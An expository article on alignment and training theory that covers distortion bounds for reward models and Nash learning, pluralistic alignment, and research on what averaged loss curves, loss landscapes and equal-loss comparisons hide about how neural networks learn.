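People with very different utilities can rank the options the same way. In the example with five people, suppose A's three supporters value A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 10 and 9. B then has the highest total, 47 against 30 for A. If A's supporters value B at only 1, their rankings do not change, but B's total falls to 23 and A becomes the better choice. No method that uses only the rankings can choose the option with the highest total in both cases.

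Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula based on that user's own utilities. A number β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a person who gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

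If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. To see how the loss arises at β = 5, suppose about 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it a little more often than not, so A wins half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly among themselves. With many answers, nobody can identify A from these data except by luck, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

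Reward models can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues proved that when there is no limit on how far training may change the language model, the distortion of an ordinary reward model is at most the square of the minimum (about 6.4 at β = 5), and that for large β it can be around twice the minimum. Developers usually limit the change to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In the proof's example, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons makes the reward model rank two common answers in the wrong order, because few comparisons are directly between them.

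Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible worst-case guarantee in every case studied. It trains the language model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without first fitting a reward model, and looks for a mixture of answers that no rival mixture beats on average. For the three voters in a cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. For the five people, it always gives A, since A beats both rivals. That is the wrong choice if A's supporters value B at 9, so the best worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure the best result for every group.

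Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since narrowed the exponential result. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, they found that it comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. When the two match, a version of the usual training that caps the rewards comes within a constant factor of the minimum. This is good evidence that disagreement among users doesn't by itself ruin a single reward. The remaining loss comes from asking each person too little. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can, under fairly mild assumptions, reveal how preferences are distributed, whereas one comparison each isn't enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is bitterly and evenly divided.

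A separate limitation is that everyone gets the same mixture of answers. If half the users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half the reverse, no common mixture can average more than 0.5, but giving each half its favourite averages 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended Nash learning to give different groups different answers, even when the groups overlap, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They proved that the extended method reaches the minimum distortion for every group at once as the number of comparisons grows. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst cases in the theory. The method can't help when every group must share one answer, as with a city's speed limit.

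### Pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, published by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues in 2024, describes three ways a model could be pluralistic, so that it serves people with different values. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in its reply. A steerable model answers from a particular point of view when asked, such as a Buddhist's or a cattle farmer's. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 70% of that population says that eating meat is acceptable, the model gives that answer 70% of the time.

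These aims suit different uses. Matching a population makes sense for a researcher simulating a survey, but someone asking a chatbot for advice probably wouldn't want it to pick an opinion at random. All three aims also require decisions about whose views to include. Someone has to choose which answers an Overton model excludes as unreasonable and which population a distributional model matches. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) concludes that developers should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this, and that institutions will have to keep renegotiating the answer.

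Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for keeping several measures even when they conflict. Their main example is fairness. Suppose a disease affects half of one group and a fifth of another. If a test misses 20% of the ill people in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are ill, then it must flag 20% of the healthy people in the first group but only 5% in the second. A test can't be equal across the groups on all three measures unless it is perfect or the disease is equally common in both. A single fairness score would hide which measure the designers had given up. Dai and Xiao also cite evidence that models can often come close to equality on all the measures at once, so the conflict may be milder in practice than in theory.

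Some critics think that adding more measures and answers isn't enough. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that pluralistic methods can keep the categories, stand-in measures and aggregation rules that designers fixed at the start. In one case, community organisations helped to train a system that generates pictures of public spaces. Participants gave 634 ideas about what makes a place inclusive, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pictures. The project used majority vote to turn their judgements on several criteria into a preferred and a rejected picture. Many comparisons were neutral, which could mean that people were torn, disagreed, or could not tell from a picture.

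The trained system's pictures still won more often than the original's. Mushkani doesn't claim that the method failed, but objects that the people affected could judge pictures and had too little power to reopen the categories or the voting rule. Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to simplify, and considers this legitimate when designers limit and document their simplifications, record dissent, and let people appeal. The case shows that a system can consult many people and still settle their disagreements by a rule they didn't choose. Nobody compared the project with one that let people challenge such decisions, so it's unknown whether that would have produced better pictures.

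## What an average loss curve hides about learning

The loss that engineers watch while they train a network is also an average, taken over examples instead of people. If ℓ(x; θ) is the loss on example x when the parameters are θ, the training loss over n examples is

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(x; θ)

When engineers plot the loss L against training steps, they usually get a smooth curve that falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Critics who make the explanation claim say this curve hides what the network has learned and when.

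Suppose a network has to learn four kinds of arithmetic problem, all equally common, and learns them one after another.

| Step | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each loss falls evenly during its own hundred steps, the average is a straight line from 4 to 0. A second network that slowly improved at all four kinds of problem at the same time would produce the same line. The average doesn't show that after 200 steps the first network subtracts perfectly but cannot divide at all.

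Quick drops in loss are visible in the average only if there are few of them. If there were four kinds of problem and the network learned each in a single step, the average would fall in four jumps of 1. With a thousand kinds, the same total fall would come in jumps of 0.004, too small to notice among the ordinary fluctuations of training. If the drops came at steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on, the curve would also flatten out, as real ones do, because the gaps between drops would keep growing.

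Researchers became interested in sudden drops in loss because a few were large enough to see. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked one such drop in language models to the formation of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In the same year Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. The training loss is already close to zero by then, so the change is visible only in the loss on new examples.

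In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the computer scientist Naomi Saphra gives a reason to look for more of these events. If a structure inside a network is responsible for an ability, the two should arise at about the same time. Saphra and colleagues found that one type of language model rapidly got better at some difficult points of grammar just after a certain structure formed. Inspecting only the finished network can be misleading. For example, image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, but the classifiers perform better if researchers stop those neurons from forming.

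### Dividing a change in the loss among the parameters

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, take each change in the loss apart with a method called Loss Change Allocation. Each parameter's contribution is roughly its slope times the distance it moves, and the contributions add up. If a training step moves the parameters from θ to θ′, then

L(θ′) − L(θ) ≈ Σ ∂L/∂θᵢ · (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)

Suppose one parameter has a slope of −2 and increases by 0.1, while another has a slope of 3 and increases by 0.02. The first contributes −0.2 to the change in loss and the second contributes +0.06, so the loss falls by 0.14 even though the second parameter moved in a direction that increases it.

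Uphill moves happen partly because training programs usually estimate the slopes from a small batch of examples, whereas Lan and colleagues calculated them over the whole training set. Another cause is that many programs keep each parameter moving in its earlier direction for a while. Because the slopes change during a step, Lan and colleagues combined the slopes at its start, middle and end, giving the middle four times as much weight as the start or end. They divided steps into shorter pieces when needed, until the contributions matched the true change in loss to within 1% over all of training.

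They applied the method to small networks that classify handwritten digits or photographs. Of the parameters that had any effect, only 50% to 58% lowered the loss in an average step, and the rest raised it. Most parameters switched back and forth between lowering and raising the loss. In one of the photograph classifiers, the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole.

Lan and colleagues then froze the last layer of that classifier at its random starting values. The other layers reduced the loss by less than before, but the final loss was still lower on average over ten runs. The method led the researchers to an improvement that the loss curve doesn't reveal, which is good evidence that it detects something real. Freezing the first layer didn't help in the same way, because the other layers' contributions to reducing the loss shrank by about as much as the first layer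 had been adding to it.

But a parameter rarely corresponds to anything a person would call a skill. The method also combines all the examples, so it cannot show which ones a particular change helped.

### POLCA: one example and one direction at a time

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that networks go through many sudden improvements, or breakthroughs, that nobody sees because the loss "collapses all variation into a single scalar". Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), follows each example separately. It also replaces single parameters with directions, along which many parameters change together in fixed proportions. For an example x and a direction b of length 1, the contribution of a training step is

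POLCA(x, b) = ⟨b, ∇ℓ(x; θ)⟩ · ⟨b, θ′ − θ⟩ + h(x, b)

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along b, and the second is how far the parameters moved along b. The last term, h, corrects for the change in slope during the step, and it turned out to matter little.

In 367 + 218, the tens digit of the answer needs a carried 1 because 7 + 8 = 15, but in 362 + 214 it doesn't. If training moves the parameters by 0.1 along a direction in which the loss has a slope of −3 for the first tens digit and 0 for the second, the loss on the first falls by 0.3 and the loss on the second stays the same. If the loss also falls for most other digits that need a carry but few that don't, the direction probably has something to do with carrying.

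To choose the directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues saved copies of the network during training. For each copy, they found the direction in which the loss curved most sharply, among those at right angles to the directions they already had. They dropped directions along which the average loss rose over training. For every example, they then added up the contributions along each remaining direction, which gave one curve per direction. A clustering program grouped curves with similar shapes within each direction, so one example could belong to several groups.

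The test used a network with about nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, and it tracked 5,000 digits of the network's answers. Clusters of ordinary loss curves largely matched the positions of the digits (thousands, hundreds, tens and ones) but did not separate the digits that needed a carry, while POLCA recovered both the positions and the carries.

| Curves that the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
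|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation, per example | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

In random sums, 45% of tens digits and about 50% of hundreds digits need a carry, so a cluster with 51.4% carries is hardly better than a random sample. The best POLCA cluster is 97.3% carries, though it misses more than a quarter of all carries. POLCA had more chances to find a good cluster, because the researchers could pick the best one from dozens of directions. But luck can't plausibly explain a share that high when every cluster had at least 150 members.

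The last column is more open to doubt. The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000, so breakthroughs after that point count as hidden. But whether a breakthrough appears along a direction can depend on how the researcher chooses the axes. Suppose the loss on one example has a slope of 1 for each of two parameters, and a step raises the first parameter by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The contributions are +1 and −1, so the drop along one axis cancels the rise along the other. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the whole slope lies along one new axis and the whole movement along the other. Both contributions are then zero, so the drop disappears even though the change in the network is the same.

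Kangaslahti and colleagues tested how much their choice of directions mattered. With random directions, the best cluster was still 90.2% carries, but only 3.1% of clusters had a breakthrough after step 1,000. When they chose directions by curvature but shuffled the order of the saved copies, the figures were 85.6% and 30.4%. Their evidence that POLCA can group examples by skill is therefore stronger than their evidence about how many hidden breakthroughs there are.

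They also trained a language model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Clustering its ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training, in the simple skill of finishing nouns that the model reads in several pieces. With POLCA, one cluster contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause, and another contained phrases that rename a noun, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way.

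Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. This is weaker evidence than the addition result, because nobody knew in advance which skills the clusters should match. A description counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of the cluster, a test that some meaningless clusters might also pass. The method also takes a lot of computing resources, since it requires many saved copies of the network and a curvature calculation for each direction.

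### Sudden learning under a smooth average

Researchers can avoid the problem of naming skills by designing their own tasks. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) describe training as acquiring "quanta", reusable computations that a network either has or lacks. They trained a network on 64 tasks, each of which asks whether two particular bits in a long string of zeros and ones differ. The network receives the string and a task label, but must learn which two bits to compare.

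Each task's loss dropped suddenly, at a different time. The average loss, weighted by how often each task appeared, fell smoothly, and its decline took 22.6 times as long as the median task's. The network usually learned common tasks before rare ones (the correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80), and new runs gave similar but somewhat weaker correlations.

Sudden learning is unusually likely on these tasks because knowing half of the solution doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who knows only one of the two bits still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether they differ. A student who knows half the vocabulary in a French text, by contrast, will understand some of it.

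In a second experiment, Minniti and colleagues used 32 tasks in which partial learning does lower the loss. Each task combines a condition of its own with one that it shares with other tasks, and the answer is "no" only if both conditions hold. Each condition holds half the time, so the correct answer is "no" a quarter of the time, and the lowest possible average loss for a network that has learned neither condition is about 0.81 bits. Learning one condition lowers this to 0.5 bits. When that condition fails, the answer is certainly "yes", and the loss is zero. When it holds, the answer depends on the other condition, so "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the loss is 1 bit. The average loss reaches zero only after the network learns both conditions.

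The researchers followed one task in detail. By their measure, the network learned the task's own condition at step 750 and the shared one at step 12,550, and its loss stayed close to 0.5 in between. This pattern supports Kangaslahti and colleagues' decision to split up the loss on single examples, since one example may depend on several skills. But the result comes from a single run, and Minniti and colleagues note that it doesn't prove the network computes the two conditions separately.

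Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary text. They trained more than a hundred language models, the largest with about six billion parameters, and recorded the loss on individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

ℓ(t) ≈ (final loss) + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

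Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, Δ is the total drop, λ is the steepness of the drop, and τ is the time when half of it has happened. Giving every token the same average shape and changing only τ still closely reproduced how fast the overall loss fell. Most tokens have an early τ and progressively fewer have a late one, which explains why the average flattens out. The models tended to learn tokens in books and general web pages early, and tokens in code late.

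The close fit shows that the timing of the drops largely determines the shape of the average. It doesn't show that each drop was sudden, because a slow decline also fits an S-shaped curve if λ is small. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to find a token's main drop in noisy data, and don't claim that learning follows the curve exactly.

Breakthroughs can also make a model worse at something. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) followed how language models learn to match verbs to subjects in sentences such as "the key to the cabinets is missing", where the noun nearer the verb is plural. Some breakthroughs greatly improved performance on one group of sentences and greatly reduced it on another, with little effect on the overall score. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on one half of a test and falls from 90% to 50% on the other, the average stays at 70%. In this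 study, scoring groups of sentences separately was enough to reveal the change, without analyzing the network's parameters.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some sudden improvements are artifacts of how researchers score models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this objection to reports that large language models abruptly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If mistakes in different digits are independent, a ten-digit answer earns credit with probability p¹⁰.

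| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, but someone who saw only the right column might think the model suddenly learned arithmetic near the end. On a test with a hundred questions, the model would probably score zero in the first two rows. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the jumps between smaller and larger models became smooth improvements. Over 92% of the jumps reported in a large collection of tests occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

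Their argument is about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to stages of training. It is a good reason to distrust a jump in accuracy, but a much weaker objection to POLCA or to the 64 tasks, because those results are about the loss. The loss falls slightly even when the probability of a correct answer rises only from 50% to 51%, so no threshold makes a gradual change look sudden.

The choice of time axis can exaggerate how suddenly the loss drops. On an ordinary graph of 100,000 steps, a drop between steps 100 and 1,000 takes up less than 1% of the width and looks almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, it takes up a fifth of the width. Anyone who calls a change sudden therefore needs to specify what they are comparing it with, as Minniti and colleagues did when they compared the average with single tasks.

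Other researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored multiple-choice tests by the probability that models gave to the right answer, and still found a sharp improvement once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that jumps remain for tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several measures of a small model's writing, including the length of its correct words, changed together around steps 230 to 250 in all five runs.

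In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues disagree with both sides. They trained hundreds of copies of small networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, some copies did well and others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any digit.

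As the networks got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually. Someone who trained one copy at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on luck. An average over copies can hide differences between them, just as an average over examples can. A mean accuracy of 50% might come from every copy getting half the answers right, or from half the copies getting everything right and the rest getting everything wrong.

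### How distinct the stages are

A model can learn some abilities abruptly and others gradually, so a sharp drop in loss doesn't show that all learning happens in separate stages. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) studied models that had to work out the meaning of symbols from examples. Their loss dropped sharply when they learned to copy a fact that had already appeared in the prompt. Later abilities, such as inferring which symbol leaves others unchanged, developed more gradually and together.

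Minniti and colleagues' data also show the limits of their on-or-off picture of learning. They trained a small model to turn numerals into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", and measured how much each training step should help each prediction. Units that were either relevant to a prediction or not accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in these measurements. The same number of units with adjustable strengths, including negative ones, accounted for 75% to 79%. More flexible units would fit the same data at least as well regardless, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the learning was a matter of degree.

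The order in which models learn skills seems to be more regular than how suddenly they learn them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks at many points in training. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then writing it in capitals. Different models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, and they usually learned the components before the combination.

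But this agreement depended on using the same pass mark for every model. It didn't hold when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score. Under a fixed pass mark, tasks that are hard for every model come late or never, so part of the shared order may reflect the tasks' difficulty rather than when learning happens. The result is still useful for knowing what a model can do at a given point, which the average loss doesn't show.

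### What the training program uses

Defenders of a single loss have a good reply to the complaint that training forces everything through one number. Each training step uses the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes, rather than the curve that engineers watch. For the network that learned addition, the gradient had about 9.5 million entries at every step. Adding 10 to the loss at every setting of the parameters would raise the whole curve but wouldn't change the slopes or any step of training. The objection is mainly about what people can learn from the curve, and they can record as many other measurements as they like.

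The reply has a limit, because the gradient is itself an average over examples:

∇L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(x; θ)

Suppose a model trains on three common problems for every rare one. The gradient is (2, 1) for a common problem and (−2, 1) for a rare one, so the average gradient is (1, 1). A small step of size ε against the average gradient changes the loss on a problem by −ε times the dot product of that problem's gradient and the average gradient. This dot product is 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3 for common problems and −2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = −1 for rare ones. The loss on common problems therefore falls by 3ε, the loss on rare problems rises by ε, and the average loss falls by 2ε. The average gradient has an entry for every parameter, but you can't tell from it that the rare problems got worse.

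A defender can answer that this is what minimising an average means, and that anyone who cares more about rare problems should give them more weight. Measurements of individual examples can help engineers choose the weights. Wang and colleagues estimated when a small model would learn each of a billion tokens, then trained it more on texts with many tokens it was expected to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Its loss on new text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. The model still trained on a single average at every step, but the engineers had used the tokens' separate loss curves to choose the weights in that average.

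Minniti and colleagues wrote a short program for naming numbers and trained a model with the same structure as the program. They then added a term to an ordinary language model's loss that rewarded it for making its internal activity resemble the first model's. The share of numbers the language model named correctly rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, and from 61.7% to 89.0% for numbers with zeros between other digits, such as 3,002. The combined loss is still a single number. It worked better because the researchers already knew the steps of the task and could write them as a program, which nobody can do for most of what language models learn.

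## How networks with the same loss can differ

The average loss hides the order in which a network learns, and it can also hide differences between trained networks. The network that treats snow as a sign of a dog is a simple example. Researchers have found many pairs of real networks that match on the usual score but behave differently on other data. Some researchers also look for signs of such differences in the loss landscape.

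### Pictures of the loss landscape

The loss landscape, in which height stands for loss, is an ordinary hilly surface if a network has only two parameters. Nobody can draw the landscape of a model with a billion parameters, so researchers draw a slice of it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, describe the usual method. They start from the trained network's parameters, θ*, choose two random directions, δ and η, and plot

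f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

for a range of values of α and β.

A slice can look like a bowl even if the full landscape isn't one. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 1 (upwards) in 990 directions and −1 (downwards) in the other ten. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of these, so it is almost always close to (990 − 10)/1,000 = 0.98. Nearly every random slice will show the network at the bottom of a smooth bowl, although the loss could fall in ten directions. Li and colleagues warn about this. They also calculated the most negative curvature at each point of their plots and found that it was very small wherever the plots looked like bowls, so their plots were not misleading in this way.

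Random slices are also bad at showing a network's path during training. In a space with a million dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.0008). A random direction is therefore nearly at right angles to the path, so the network hardly seems to move in the plot. When Li and colleagues instead chose the two directions with principal component analysis, their plots captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path.

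A more serious problem is that sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around a minimum, depends on the scale of the parameters. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should return the input unchanged. Its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same outputs and a loss of zero. If we raise b by 0.1, ab becomes 1.1 at the first setting, for a loss of 0.01, and 2 at the second, for a loss of 1. The second minimum therefore looks a hundred times as steep, even though the two networks are equivalent. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to build pairs of equivalent networks that differ in sharpness.

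Their result mattered because many researchers believed that networks in flat parts of the landscape do better on new examples. Li and colleagues trained one image classifier with small batches of pictures and another with large batches. In ordinary plots, the small-batch classifier was in the flatter place. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters, the small-batch classifier was in the sharper place. It did better on new pictures both times.

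To correct for scale, Li and colleagues scaled each part of a random direction to match the size of the corresponding part of the network. After this correction, flatter minima went with fewer errors on new pictures. But *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) found that for some networks the loss in corrected plots still rises to enormous values, because the correction doesn't control how much each layer's output changes.

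### The same score from different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. On the standard test, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

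The researchers then tested the copies on syntax, including questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer". Accuracy on the swapped questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst copies seem to have used a shortcut, answering that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. This shortcut fails on every swapped question, but if it fails on only one standard question in a hundred, relying on it lowers a copy's score on the standard test by at most one percentage point.

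McCoy and colleagues compared accuracy, but copies with equal accuracy can have different losses if some are more confident than others. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared networks with the same loss. They generated artificial sentences from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196. They trained two networks with 235 million parameters each to fill in missing words. They trained one in the ordinary way and gave the other an extra objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks without raising its loss. They then froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on their internal features to identify parts of the grammar behind each sentence.

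| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to be less useful | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is an imaginary model whose only features are the correct probabilities for the missing word. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst results, because a simple classifier cannot easily recover the grammar from those probabilities. Low loss requires good predictions, but networks can make the same predictions using internal features that differ in how useful they are for other tasks.

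The middle row is an artificial case, since nobody would normally train a model to be less useful. But Liu and colleagues also found differences in models trained in the usual way. Their accuracy on later tasks kept rising after their loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

### Equal loss in recent language models

BERT and the networks of Liu and colleagues are small by current standards, but researchers have since found similar gaps in larger models trained on real text. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with three billion parameters on the same data. The loss on new text from the same sources was 1.606 with a standard training program and 1.602 with their own program, Nexus.

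| Test | Standard program | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The small difference in loss probably doesn't explain the gain. Another training program, Muon, lowered the loss seven times as much (by 0.029) but raised the average score by only 2.3 points.

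Nexus favours parameter settings that suit every source of data over settings that compromise between sources. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on each of two sources is the squared distance from that source's best setting, plus a constant. In one region of the landscape, the best settings are 0 and 2 and the constants are zero, so each loss is 1 at θ = 1. In another region, both sources have their best setting at 11 and a constant of 1, so each loss is also 1 at θ = 11. A third source of the same general kind might have its best setting at 3 in the first region, for a loss of 4 at θ = 1. In the second region, its best setting is probably close to 11, for a loss of about 1 at θ = 11. Chen and colleagues steer training towards the second kind of region by favouring steps on which the gradients from different batches agree.

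The ordinary loss still mattered. With stronger steering, the gradients agreed more, but the loss rose to 1.622 and the average score fell to 37.7%. Some of the improvement also appeared in the loss on a separate collection of text, which fell from 1.302 to 1.290.

A model with a higher loss can even perform better. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models with one billion parameters. Stronger weight decay raised the loss after pretraining from 2.609 to 2.621 or 2.706, but the models with the higher losses did noticeably better on reasoning tests after further training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that when a model is adapted to a new language, leaving English out of the new training text hardly affects how well the model predicts that language, but badly damages its ability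 to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

A single model can also change a lot between nearby points in training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of OLMo3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on prompts that suggest two different rules. For example, a prompt might give the sums 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, and then ask for 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern in the answers gives 4, and doing the subtraction gives 8. After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, the model got 81% of such questions right. After 2.19 trillion it got none right, and after 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Its loss and its scores on common tests looked stable throughout.

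The swings remained when Wen and colleagues used the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. A single extra training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the parameters of five saved copies made the swings smaller but did not remove them. The researchers think that the model contains both ways of answering and that these compete for its limited capacity. If so, the model may have retained the ability to subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens. All the prompts in this test suggest the same misleading pattern, so a modest shift in the balance between the two ways of answering could change nearly every answer.

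On ordinary text, language models are much more alike. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied over 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions for individual words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. The models also went through the same phases in training. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' results, because prompts where two rules conflict are rare in ordinary text, so a model's behaviour on them has little effect on the average.

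### Paths between two solutions

Researchers can sometimes detect that two networks use different rules without designing a special test, by looking at the landscape between them. If the networks have parameters θ_A and θ_B, the straight path between them is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

with α going from 0 to 1. Halfway along, every parameter is the average of its values in the two networks. If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the loss rises to 0.9 somewhere on the path, there is a barrier of 0.5. Two networks with almost no barrier between them are linearly connected. Even when the straight path has a barrier, researchers can usually find a curved path along which the loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight connections usually require the networks to share the early part of their training, or require researchers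 to match up their parts first.

The matching is necessary because a barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network has two units and adds their outputs, max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). With weights (1, −1), it returns the absolute value of x, so 3 and −3 both give 3. With weights (−1, 1), it computes the same function, because the units have only swapped places. Halfway between these two settings, the weights are (0, 0) and the network returns zero for every input.

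Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that solutions found by ordinary training are linearly connected once such swaps are undone. According to *BUMP* (2026), other researchers confirmed this first for some very wide networks and later for more types of network. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extended the approach to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, by allowing for other changes besides swaps.

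Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found networks that don't fit this pattern. They picked the five of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT that best resisted the word-overlap shortcut and the five that resisted it least. Paths between two copies from the same group had little or no barrier, but paths between copies from different groups had large barriers, even though the researchers measured the loss only on the standard test. A program for matching units found no swaps that would lower these barriers.

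Juneja and colleagues then sorted all the copies into groups based on the barriers between them. A copy's group predicted its accuracy on the syntax test much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. They found similar groups among models trained to recognise paraphrases. Models near the middle of a group moved further into it during training, so researchers may be able to predict early which rule a model will end up using. But the groups also differed in their scores on the standard test, so those scores partly reflected the difference between them.

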